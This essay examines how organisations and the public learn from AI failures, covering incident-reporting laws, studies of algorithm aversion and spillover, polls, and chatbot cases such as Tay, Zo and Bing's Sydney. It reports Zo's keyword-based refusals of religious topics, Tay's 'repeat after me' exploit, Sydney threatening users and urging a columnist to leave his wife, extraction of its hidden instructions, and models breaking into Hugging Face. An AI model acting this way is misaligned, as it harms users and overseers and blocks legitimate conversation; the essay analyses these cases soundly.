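In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes and kept the knowledge longer. Learning from failure may be unusually easy in rocketry because failed launches are hard to miss or conceal, as the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) pointed out.

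*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* casts doubt on the standard method in this field, which is to estimate an equation like this:

chance of failure = *α* + *β*₁ × (past successes) + *β*₂ × (past failures).

If *β*₂, the estimated effect of past failures on the chance of another, is negative, researchers conclude that organisations learn from failure. The paper applied the equation to random data in which every attempt had the same 1 per cent chance of failing, so no learning was possible. In one set of 1,000 attempts, each past failure still appeared to cut the chance of another by 3 percentage points, a statistically significant result. This happens because successes accumulate between failures, and each run of successes ends with a failure. The equation therefore links past successes to a higher chance of failure and compensates by linking past failures to a lower one.

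With a corrected method, the paper found no direct evidence of learning from failed liver transplants. In some versions of the analysis, one failure was associated with a higher chance of another soon afterwards. The paper lists the airline and rocket studies among those that used similar equations, but it did not rerun them. The criticism probably weakens the rocket result more than the airline result, because the rocket result depends on counts of past failures, while the airline result depends on the variety of causes. These studies give little reason to assume that organisations usually learn from a single accident, although some do, as Uber did when it changed its software after the Tempe crash.

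### How people decided what the 2016 Tesla crash meant

Lawmakers, customers and rival companies also have to work out what an accident means. Stilgoe, in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, calls this social learning, the process by which a society and its institutions make sense of something new. His main case is the death of Joshua Brown in May 2016, near Williston, Florida. Brown's Tesla was on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. The car drove at 74 miles per hour into the side of a white truck crossing the highway, and neither Brown nor Autopilot braked. Brown's hands had been off the wheel for 37 minutes of the 40-minute journey.

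The public learned of the crash about six weeks later, when Tesla described it in a blog post. Critics complained that Tesla had kept quiet about it while selling $1.46 billion of shares. When the editor of Fortune argued that investors should have been told, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told him to "do the bloody math" and said that Autopilot would save about half a million lives a year if everybody had it. Musk later said that journalists who discouraged people from using automated cars were killing people.

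Stilgoe objects that Musk reduces the issue to whether automated cars crash less often than human drivers. This leaves out whether the name "Autopilot" led drivers to trust the system too much and whether a carmaker should test unfinished software on its customers. The arithmetic was also weak, because it assumed that Autopilot would halve deaths on all the world's roads, when Tesla owners were using it mostly on open highways.

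Officials drew different lessons from the same crash. Florida's police blamed the truck driver for failing to give way. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, treated Autopilot as a set of separate driving aids, noted that its automatic braking was not meant for crossing traffic, and advised drivers to read their manuals. The NTSB partly blamed Autopilot's design, because it had let Brown ignore the road for so long. Stilgoe suspects the regulator would have seen the matter differently if the car had killed a pedestrian.

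Tesla called the crash exceptional, but it soon changed Autopilot to make more use of radar, require hands on the wheel more often and lock out drivers who ignored the warnings. Tesla learned from the failure, but everyone else learned much less, a problem that Stilgoe calls the privatisation of learning. An NTSB staff member said the car's data showed that it had not detected the truck, but not why, so outsiders could not tell whether Tesla's changes had dealt with the cause.

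### Duties to report and what they miss

Reporting laws limit a company's freedom to keep failures private. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* reports that, as of November 2025, only China, the European Union, South Korea and California had adopted such laws specifically for general-purpose AI. The United States had no federal equivalent, although federal rules already required reports of crashes involving automated cars.

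The EU's AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" to national regulators, but this requirement had not taken effect by November 2025. Developers of general-purpose models can sign a separate code of practice that includes incident reporting. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state and creates a hotline for the public.

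Evidence from data breaches suggests that duties to report incidents can work if they are tightly defined. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites a study in which mandatory breach reporting to US state authorities reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 per cent. Where the law exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

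Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They borrowed from rules for disease outbreaks and finance, and applied the criteria to ten cases.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers' use of Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok | Escalate |
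| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
| Websites that planted disinformation in chatbots' training data | Escalate |
| Exposed user database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Coding agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
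| Israeli military's use of AI to identify targets | Discard (outside the scope) |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard (AI not a cause) |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as the espionage. Gomez and colleagues used the harder cases to look for gaps in the European and Californian laws, as they stood in April 2026. Most triggers in both laws require confirmed harm, but a developer whose model has helped someone design a weapon may never learn what that person did next. On their reading, California's only trigger that does not depend on harm is a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. International health rules, by contrast, require a country to report any case of smallpox at once.

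The laws also assess incidents one at a time, so each of the roughly 6,700 sexualised images that Grok's users made per hour at the peak might count as only moderately harmful. Some thresholds are too vague for a developer to test incidents against, such as the EU's "breaches of fundamental rights obligations". California's thresholds are clear but high, at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, so a cyberattack that caused moderate harm to 10,000 people could fall below them.

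Some ongoing harms have no starting point. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking while using ChatGPT. A rule requiring such harm to be reported would always be triggered, so regulators would learn nothing new from it. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which track their usual losses from fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set limit.

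The test used ten hand-picked incidents, so it cannot show what share of serious harms the laws miss, and its scoring involved judgement. The criteria call for escalation when an incident reaches level 4 out of 5 in any single category of harm. Neither the Grok deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached that level, yet the final results list both as escalated. The gaps in the laws are still clear from their wording, which makes a single dramatic failure more likely to reach a regulator than a slow harm that affects many more people.

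### Treating incident counts like disease reports

Public health agencies have long worked with late, incomplete and uneven reports of disease. Abraham and colleagues propose handling reports of AI incidents the same way. They correct the counts for reporting delays, which averaged 170 days for automated cars, then for amount of use and media attention. They aim to place each type of incident in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", so that governments can match their response to the phase.

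After the corrections, the deepfake series jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. For automated cars, the method failed its main test, because phases calculated from the database matched those calculated from California's crash reports in only 15 per cent of months. Chance alone would have matched about 10 per cent.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. To illustrate this, they use news reports to identify the main changes in California's automated car fleets. They did this in hindsight, so it is unclear how well a panel of experts would judge the phase as events unfolded. Such declarations can be very influential. In 2026 a post on the database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model", and four days later The Guardian reported this as the finding of a study.

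Recorded incidents with automated cars rose sharply after the fatal Tesla and Uber crashes of 2016 and 2018, then returned to their usual level within six to twelve months. Because the database tracks actual collisions poorly, it seems at least as likely that journalists reported more failures after a famous one made them newsworthy as that the cars temporarily became more dangerous. If increased reporting explains the rise, a single failure can make a technology seem to be getting worse just when lawmakers are deciding how to respond.

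## How people judge other AI systems after one fails

Most people who hear about an AI failure never use the system that failed. A fatal crash involving one company's self-driving car can hurt a rival only if people treat it as evidence about the rival's cars too. Spillover occurs when one system's conduct changes how people judge others. It matters for over-correction because people who avoid a sound system because a different one failed lose its benefits (*B*) without preventing any harm (*H*).

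### Losing confidence in the system that erred

The best-known experiments concern only the system that made the mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with 2,367 participants. In the basic design, participants and a statistical model each forecast how real business students had ranked in their class, as a percentile. Some participants first saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, some saw the results of 15 of a person's, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether the person's forecasts or the model's would decide their own cash bonus.

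The model did better in every study. People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in forecasting students' results, and 90 to 97 per cent larger in ranking US states by airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This held even among those who saw both the model's and the person's results, 83 per cent of whom had seen the model do better. Seeing a person's mistakes did not make participants significantly less likely to bet on that person. Dietvorst and colleagues use the term "algorithm aversion" for this preference for a less accurate human forecaster.

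The effect varied a lot between studies. The published test results imply that seeing both sets of forecasts correlated with rejecting the model at 0.38 and 0.23 in two student studies, but at only 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline studies, where the model's lead was much larger. The tasks differed in other ways too, but a large enough lead seems to persuade some people to use the model despite its errors.

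Some loss of confidence was also reasonable. The experimenters had told participants that the model was sophisticated, yet its forecasts of students' results missed by about 23 percentiles on average. Guessing the 50th percentile every time would have missed by about 25. Participants' bets are harder to defend, because after seeing the model's results in the first study, they were about equally confident in the model and in themselves, yet most still bet on themselves.

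### From one system to others

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested whether distrust spreads to systems that have not failed. They ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants and registered their plans in advance. In one study, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell suddenly from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or, for the second group, a person) doing the same job in Kentucky was to miscalculate.

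Participants expected another algorithm to fail more than they expected another person to. Longoni and colleagues call this difference algorithmic transference. The last column of the table gives its size in standard deviations (*d*).

| Failure in the story | Participants | Rating of another algorithm | Rating of another person | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
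| Social security benefits | 300, matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Fraud checks on benefit claims | 202 people trained or working in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Family benefits | 201 parents or expectant parents | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Consumer complaints | 200 online workers | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |

These are small to medium effects. At a *d* of 0.35, a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other story about 60 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. At 0.65 the figure is about 68 per cent.

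Every participant read about a failure, so the studies cannot show what people would have expected without one. Participants may already have thought that algorithms miscalculate benefits more often than officials do. In some studies, Longoni and colleagues told all participants that 35 to 40 per cent of benefit calculations are wrong, but they gave no separate figures for algorithms and people.

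*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) included the missing comparison, a version of the story in which nothing went wrong. The study tested moral spillover, in which one agent's wrongdoing changes how people judge its whole group morally. In the bad version, an office assistant downloaded malicious software to excuse its falling behind, and disrupted its colleagues' work. In the neutral version, it downloaded ordinary software. Participants rated how likely the assistant and others like it were to act immorally, again from 1 to 7.

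In the first experiment, with 720 participants, spillover occurred for both kinds of assistant. The wrongdoing raised the rating of chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93, and that of human assistants in general from 2.67 to 3.49. The rise was larger for chatbots, but the difference could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated how likely AIs in general and humans in general were to behave immorally. The rating of AIs rose from 2.51 to 3.61, about two-fifths as much as Ezal's own rating rose. The rating of humans rose only from 4.05 to 4.15. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it applies only to the change in ratings, because even after the sabotage participants thought AIs less likely than humans to behave immorally.

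The two experiments differed in three ways (the name, the wider groups and having everyone rate both groups), so they cannot show which change removed the spillover among humans. More participants than expected also failed a check on whether the assistant was a human or an AI, possibly because they found it hard to imagine software wanting an excuse for late work, as it did in the story.

### Why people treat AI systems as alike

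Longoni and colleagues explain transference by the familiar finding in social psychology that people see groups they do not belong to as more uniform than their own. If all algorithms are much the same, one failure is good evidence about the rest. The 300 people they surveyed did regard algorithms as outsiders. They rated how far algorithms belonged to their own group at 1.9 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for other people.

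In the study of unemployment benefits, participants also rated algorithms doing such work as more similar to one another (5.60) than people doing it (4.46). This difference statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure. But participants rated similarity after predicting the second failure, so some may have been justifying their prediction.

A study with 403 participants is better evidence because it changed what people believed. Longoni and colleagues told half of them that different states used different contractors and that the resulting algorithms had little in common. In that half, the gap between algorithm and person was 0.19 points and not statistically significant, compared with 0.89 points in the other half. If participants had simply disliked algorithms or held them to a higher standard, the gap should have remained. But the instructions explicitly said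 that the algorithms would be hard to group together, so the study is stronger evidence that people can be persuaded out of transference than that assumed similarity normally causes it.

Other explanations have less support. Ignorance about AI does not seem to be the cause, since scores on a 16-question test about AI made no difference and people with a background in technology showed the effect too. Participants attributed the algorithm's failure to internal causes more than they did the person's, but this did not explain the gap either. Discomfort with new technology does seem to matter. In a study of 400 people, transference was significant only among those who scored above 3.17 out of 5 for such discomfort, where the average was 3.41. Assumed similarity alone would not predict this, unless people comfortable with technology also see more variety in it.

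Manoli and colleagues suggest that people may instead have too little experience of AI to hold settled views about it. That would make them like the undecided person in the Bayesian example. People have met so many humans that one more bad one barely changes their view of the rest. If this explanation is right, spillover should weaken as people use AI more, whereas if the cause is assumed similarity, it should weaken only as they learn to tell systems apart. Neither set of experiments followed people over time, so neither can show which explanation is right.

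Whether it is a mistake to generalise from one system's failure depends on what the systems share. Longoni and colleagues point out that US agencies build their own systems or buy them from different contractors, so a fault in one state's system is weak evidence of a fault in another's. But Uber's test cars shared their software's faults, and two chatbots built on one language model may well fail in the same way. To judge whether a failure is likely to recur elsewhere, readers need to know who made the system, but many headlines mention only "an algorithm" or "AI".

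The wording used to describe a failure may affect how far distrust spreads. In a further study of 299 people, Longoni and colleagues attributed the same failure to an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants rated the chance of another failure at 5.14 for a different algorithm, 4.46 for a different person and 4.21 for a different brand. An AI developer's rivals therefore probably suffer less when journalists attribute a failure to that developer than when they attribute it to AI.

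### Whether distrust changes what people do

In three studies, Longoni and colleagues also asked whether participants would apply for a public service if their own state used an algorithm (or a person) to run it. Those who had read about a failed algorithm were less willing, by 0.5 to 1 point on a 7-point scale. The expectation that the second system would fail accounted for only 24 to 30 per cent of the difference. Much of the rest may be reluctance to deal with an algorithm at all, which people could have felt without reading about any failure. Lower willingness to apply might mean that some people don't claim a benefit they need, although in the study of disability benefits even those who read the algorithm story were on average more likely than not to apply.

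Participants also reported only what they intended to do. Most earned 35 cents for imagining that they needed help, and someone who really cannot pay the rent may apply for help whatever software the state uses. The experiments did not test the executives who decide whether to withdraw a product or the officials who decide whether to ban one, who also have lawyers, engineers and budgets to consider.

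When the second state's algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision, participants rated the chance of error at 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm working alone and 4.60 for a person. The promise of human oversight was therefore enough to remove the spillover. This could tempt a company or government to add an overseer mainly to reassure people, even though overseers can fail too, as the one in the Uber car in Tempe did when she looked away from the road.

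### Evidence that people keep trusting automation

Outside the laboratory, people often trust automation too much, as Joshua Brown did in his Tesla. Some Uber operators still broke the company's phone policy after his death became public. They had presumably heard about crashes involving other companies' cars, but watching their own car finish the same routes day after day probably influenced them more.

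This is compatible with the forecasting experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues' model got most of its forecasts of students' results visibly wrong, whereas a car that fails once in thousands of miles looks perfect on nearly every trip. People may well abandon systems that often make small errors and become careless with systems whose errors are large but rare. If so, the systems people reject after seeing them fail will not always be the most dangerous.

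Researchers have also found that people do not avoid algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They object that other researchers cite the 2015 experiments as evidence of how often people use algorithms, although those experiments tested how people react after seeing an algorithm err. That reaction can be reduced. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reports that people will use algorithms if they can modify them, even slightly. Longoni and colleagues cite a study in which reliance on an algorithm that could learn fell no more after an error than reliance on a person.

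Studies have found both more and less blame for machines than for humans, including in the case of automated cars. Longoni and colleagues cite research in which people found harm to pedestrians more permissible when an automated car caused it than when a human driver did. Manoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which 248 participants consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same accident, especially when the victim died. These results are too mixed to assume that the public reacts more harshly to a death because a machine was driving.

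Meanwhile, AI use has kept growing. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of its polling from August 2026, reports that 24 per cent of Americans said they used AI tools often, up from 17 per cent the previous autumn. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that more than half of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026 said they used AI for research, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose sharply. Many people evidently use AI despite thinking it is bad for them overall, so falling approval is a poor guide to whether they will stop using it.

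Growing familiarity has not made Americans like AI more either. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that 70 per cent now call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64 per cent in 2024, but the share who believe it does more harm than good is also higher than in past years. These findings do not test whether experience weakens spillover, because people can dislike AI for reasons unconnected with any failure, such as its effect on jobs.

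### Polls before and after the July 2026 breach

When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, pollsters were already regularly asking Americans about AI. If one dramatic failure turns people against AI as a whole, these polls should show a jump in negative views after the disclosure.

Quinnipiac provides the best comparison because it asked about harm in daily life both before and after the breach. The share expecting more harm than good rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University, 2025) to 55 per cent in March 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, put it at 53 per cent. The large rise therefore came before the breach, with no further rise after it.

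Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a rise in concern that appears to show the opposite, but may be due to chance or later news. In its September poll with Ipsos, 39 per cent of respondents said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August and the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. Both polls followed OpenAI's disclosure, so they don't compare opinion before and after it. The September poll's margin of error was 3 points, and if August's was similar, the margin on the change is about 4, which is larger than the rise. By September, 69 per cent of respondents had also followed reports that AI companies themselves were calling for slower development and more oversight, which could explain a real rise just as well as the disclosure could.

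A longer survey series gives some idea of what moves opinion. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. This was the only big jump, and it came after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, when AI became a product that millions of people could try. The latest survey was in June 2026, a month before the disclosure, so it provides a baseline for the next survey.

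Many other polls appeared in the autumn, but a poll taken only once cannot show a change in opinion. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported in October that 64 per cent of Americans held that view, but the figure might have been much the same in June.

The breach may have had effects that the polls could not detect. Quinnipiac's September poll came two months after the disclosure, long enough for a brief alarm to pass. Its question was about daily life, and people could become much more afraid of autonomous AI agents without expecting them to affect their own daily lives. When Quinnipiac asked directly which danger worried people more, 33 per cent chose autonomous agents harming humanity and 52 per cent chose people using AI to do so. A pollster could better isolate the breach's effect by interviewing the same people before and after it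 and checking which of them had heard about it.

These polls also don't clearly show what the public wanted lawmakers to do about the breach. In September, 86 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Without an earlier answer to the same question, nobody can tell how much of that support resulted from the breach.

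## Withdrawal by the developer: Microsoft's Tay and later chatbots

Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after launching it and never deliberately brought it back. But the company kept its Chinese chatbot, XiaoIce, running and soon released a successor to Tay.

### XiaoIce and the aim of Tay

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in May 2014. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) describe the chatbot as a companion with the persona of an 18-year-old girl, meant to form long-term emotional bonds with its users. They measured its success by the average number of turns in a conversation.

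| Version launched | Active users (millions) | Average turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | 2.9 | 5 |
| July 2014 | 5 | 7 |
| August 2015 | 20 | 19 |
| August 2016 | 150 | 23 |
| August 2017 | 500 | 23 |
| July 2018 | 660 | 23 |

"Active users" here means everyone who had subscribed, and the later figures include versions in other countries. Even so, the total grew more than thirtyfold between August 2015 and July 2018, so Tay's failure in March 2016 did not stop Microsoft from developing chatbots.

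Peter Lee, then a head of research at Microsoft, explained in the company's apology that XiaoIce's popularity in China had made Microsoft wonder whether a similar chatbot would appeal to people in a very different culture. Tay, aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24, was its first attempt to find out. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft said at the launch that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its speech to each person.

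XiaoIce's record did not reliably predict how Americans would treat Tay. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes the journalist Peter Bright, who suspected that Chinese censorship had protected XiaoIce because users who fed it forbidden material risked losing their accounts. Microsoft confirmed to Lui that it also filtered some topics itself (*Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*, 2016).

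XiaoIce later failed as well, by Chinese standards. *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017) reports that the internet company Tencent removed it from a chat app in August 2017 after it told a user that its "China dream is to go to America".

### What is known about Tay's fault

Tay went online on 23 March 2016. It soon had more than 50,000 followers on Twitter and sent over 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). That is about 100 a minute. Nobody has published a count of the offensive ones, so Tay's failure rate is unknown.

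The most detailed timeline comes from a blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), written without access to Tay's code. Users of the message board 4chan began trying to corrupt Tay at about 11:00 but had little success until about 16:50, when somebody discovered that Tay would repeat any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, instructions were on 4chan. Many of Tay's worst tweets were therefore word-for-word copies of what users had just typed.

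Lee wrote that Microsoft had built a lot of filtering into Tay and stress-tested it, but that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability the company had overlooked. He did not say what the vulnerability was. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) provides independent evidence of the filtering, noting that Tay had prepared responses about Eric Garner, a Black man who died in 2014 after police put him in a chokehold.

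Many journalists reported that Tay had learned racism from the people it talked to. Microsoft encouraged this reading in its first statement, which called Tay "a machine learning project" and linked its bad responses to its learning (quoted in Ingram, 2016, *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*). But even if Microsoft designed Tay to learn from users, abuse from some users that day may not have changed what Tay told others.

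There is little evidence that Tay reused phrases that users had inserted. Exploring Possibility Space at first asserted that it did, but withdrew the claim after searching for an example and finding none. The usual counterexample is Tay's answer to a question about whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist: "Ricky Gervais learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism." IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) treats this as something Tay picked up from trolls. The blogger thought it was more likely a garbled sentence of the kind that such programs often build from a large stock of text. Tay also answered a question about whether the Holocaust happened with "It was made up", which could have come from material collected before the launch or from that day's users. Only Microsoft's logs could show where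 these answers came from. When BuzzFeed News asked how Tay worked, the company replied that this was "part of the special sauce".

The uncertain explanation later became official. In October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, released a guide to attacks on machine learning, which Microsoft announced in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). The guide's *Case Studies Page* lists Tay as a case of data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt the data a system learns from. It cites only Lee's post, which does not give this explanation, and the IEEE Spectrum article. Microsoft's engineers may have known more than they published, but the guide does not show whether they did.

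The two explanations call for different fixes. If the main problem was the repeat command, Microsoft could have deleted it and tested more carefully for leftover features. If Tay was learning abuse from some users and repeating it to others, the company had to restrict how it learned. Pandorabots, a firm that hosts chatbots, already had such a restriction. Its chief executive told Quartz that a human supervisor had to approve anything a user taught a bot before the bot could use it with other people. The chief executive also said that organised trolls had tried several times to corrupt the firm's best-known bot and failed.

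### Zo and the avoidance of whole topics

Microsoft accidentally re-released Tay for a short time a few days later, during testing. Tay promoted drug use and then tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second until the company shut it down, according to Laptop Mag's *Think Grok is bad?*. When asked in October 2016 whether Tay might return, Microsoft said "We won't back down", VentureBeat's *Microsoft's Zo chatbot refuses to talk politics* reported.

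In December 2016, less than nine months after Tay, Microsoft (2016) introduced another English-language chatbot, Zo, built on the same technology as XiaoIce. It began on the messaging app Kik and later spread to other services. BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft's chatbot Zo calls the Quran violent* reported that Zo also shared its underlying technology with Tay, although Microsoft described Zo's version as more evolved.

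The most visible change was that Zo refused to discuss politics or religion. Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, based on more than a year of conversations with Zo, found that particular words triggered the refusal regardless of context. Zo answered "I get bullied sometimes" with sympathy, but adding "for being Muslim" made it say that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It shut down a remark about a bar mitzvah but replied warmly to one about going to church. If a user persisted, Zo left the conversation.

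The filter also let through some content it was supposed to block. In 2017, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter in its fourth message that the Quran was "very violent", although the reporter had asked about healthcare. Microsoft said such responses were rare, took action against them and kept Zo running. It reacted more calmly than it had to Tay, probably because the remark was made in a private chat and nobody was coordinating an attack.

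Zo's filter looks like an over-correction. It disadvantaged Jewish and Muslim teenagers, who were among the people Tay's abuse had targeted, and it did not address the repeat command or the way the chatbot learned. A narrower measure, such as Pandorabots' human approval, was available. But nobody measured how much abuse the filter prevented, and a chatbot that talked freely about religion with teenagers in 2017 would probably have given worse replies than "pass". After Quartz asked about the refusals, Zo became less abrupt about some of the words, so Microsoft could evidently relax the filter easily.

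Zo also let Microsoft learn from conversations with users again, which was most of what it had lost with Tay. By 2018 the company told Quartz it was working with over 100 million conversations, about a thousand times the number of tweets Tay had sent. Microsoft learned least about the subjects that had caused trouble with Tay, because Zo cut those conversations short.

Microsoft also did not give up on chatbots that learn from their users. Three of its employees wrote in *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) that a social chatbot needs to keep learning from its interactions with people. But the company had become more cautious about newer systems. Bill Dolan, a longtime Microsoft researcher, complained that his team needed real users to say what a new conversational system got right and wrong, while Microsoft was wary of releasing it because its flaws could bring bad press. His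 complaint is the most direct evidence that fear of another embarrassment slowed learning at Microsoft. In *To give AI the gift of gab*, Metz and Collins open their account of this new generation of systems with Tay, though they call Tay "old technology".

### Internal review and the launch of Bing's chatbot

Microsoft's leaders say that Tay changed how the company governs AI. In 2017 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the episode had "really influenced our design principles" and that designers had to foresee such attacks (Shepherd, *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*). Around that time, Microsoft set up Aether, a committee of researchers, engineers and lawyers that advises its leaders on AI ethics. The company published six AI principles in 2018 and created an Office of Responsible AI in 2019 to write internal rules and review sensitive uses.

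Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" in an interview quoted in *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023). He added that this earlier work on principles was why staff resisted OpenAI's new model less than one might expect. Mollman goes further and suggests that Tay's failure helped Microsoft get ahead of Google.

Both executives had an interest in describing an embarrassment as a lesson. Google also published AI principles in 2018, after its employees protested against a military contract, so Microsoft might well have written its own without Tay. Tay may have made the work more urgent and given its supporters an example that nobody at the company could dismiss.

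Scott's interview came out on 10 February 2023, three days after Microsoft launched a chatbot based on an OpenAI model in its Bing search engine. Within days, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. On 16 February the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a two-hour exchange in which it called itself Sydney, its internal code name, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

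This time Microsoft kept the product running. It explained that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. On 17 February it limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 a day. It raised the per-conversation limit to six turns within a week and to 30 by June.

Microsoft said that most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Capping the length of conversations therefore removed the riskiest use while barely affecting people who were searching for information. Raising the cap in steps also let engineers see whether the trouble came back. Under the rule for pausing, this narrower measure made a full withdrawal hard to justify.

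The design of Bing's chatbot seems to have reflected Tay's specific lesson, and it at least prevented the same fault from recurring in the same form. The model did not update itself as it talked, so one user's abuse could not directly change what it told the next. Users could still influence it indirectly, because it could search the web. When a student who had published its hidden instructions asked what it thought of him, it found his posts and called him a threat.

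Microsoft only partly applied the broader lesson that a company should expect persistent and hostile users. It admitted people gradually from a waiting list, but it did not test long conversations enough. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that in November 2022 someone had already complained on Microsoft's own support forum that a test version called Sydney was rude and hostile. A review office is of limited use if such a complaint does not reach it or does not delay a launch. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's principles to products, although the Office of Responsible AI remained.

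Part of the lesson from Tay also did not apply to the new technology. Tay's engineers could have deleted a command, but nobody had written a rule that made Bing's chatbot profess love, so there was no rule to delete. A filter for religious or political words would not have stopped it either.

Microsoft's different response in 2023 may have had more to do with money than with anything it learned in 2016. Tay was an experiment that earned nothing, whereas Bing's chatbot was an attempt to take search users from Google. Limiting the chatbot may still have hurt Bing. Siegler, a technology commentator, writes that Microsoft "pulled it back and never recovered". But Siegler also calls the original product very clunky and thinks the bigger mistake was letting OpenAI launch ChatGPT first, so on this account the limits were at most one reason Bing failed to catch up.

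### How other developers responded

In June 2015 a Black software developer, Jacky Alciné, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend as gorillas. Google apologised. According to Quartz, the training data contained too few Black faces, but instead of correcting the data Google blocked the labels "gorilla", "monkey" and "chimp". Google confirmed to Wired in January 2018 that the block was still in place, although the image-recognition service it sold to other companies could identify gorillas. In May 2023 the New York Times found that Google Photos still could not find gorillas in a test collection. Apple's photo app could not either, possibly because Apple wanted to avoid the same embarrassment. Few people lose much when they cannot search their photos for gorillas, so the block is hard to call an over-correction. But users cannot tell from the app whether the software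 would still make the original mistake.

Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica in November 2022, after three days. Galactica was a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other texts, and Meta had promoted it as a tool for summarising research and writing scientific articles. Users showed that it produced fluent nonsense with invented references, including an article on the history of bears in space. Meta left the model available for download, so researchers could keep studying its faults. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented references but became one of the fastest-growing products ever. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, blamed Galactica's end on hostile Twitter users, but Meta had also promised scientists more reliability than the model had. In August 2022, however, Meta had kept its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online after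 the chatbot repeated antisemitic claims, arguing that developers need public demos to make such systems robust.

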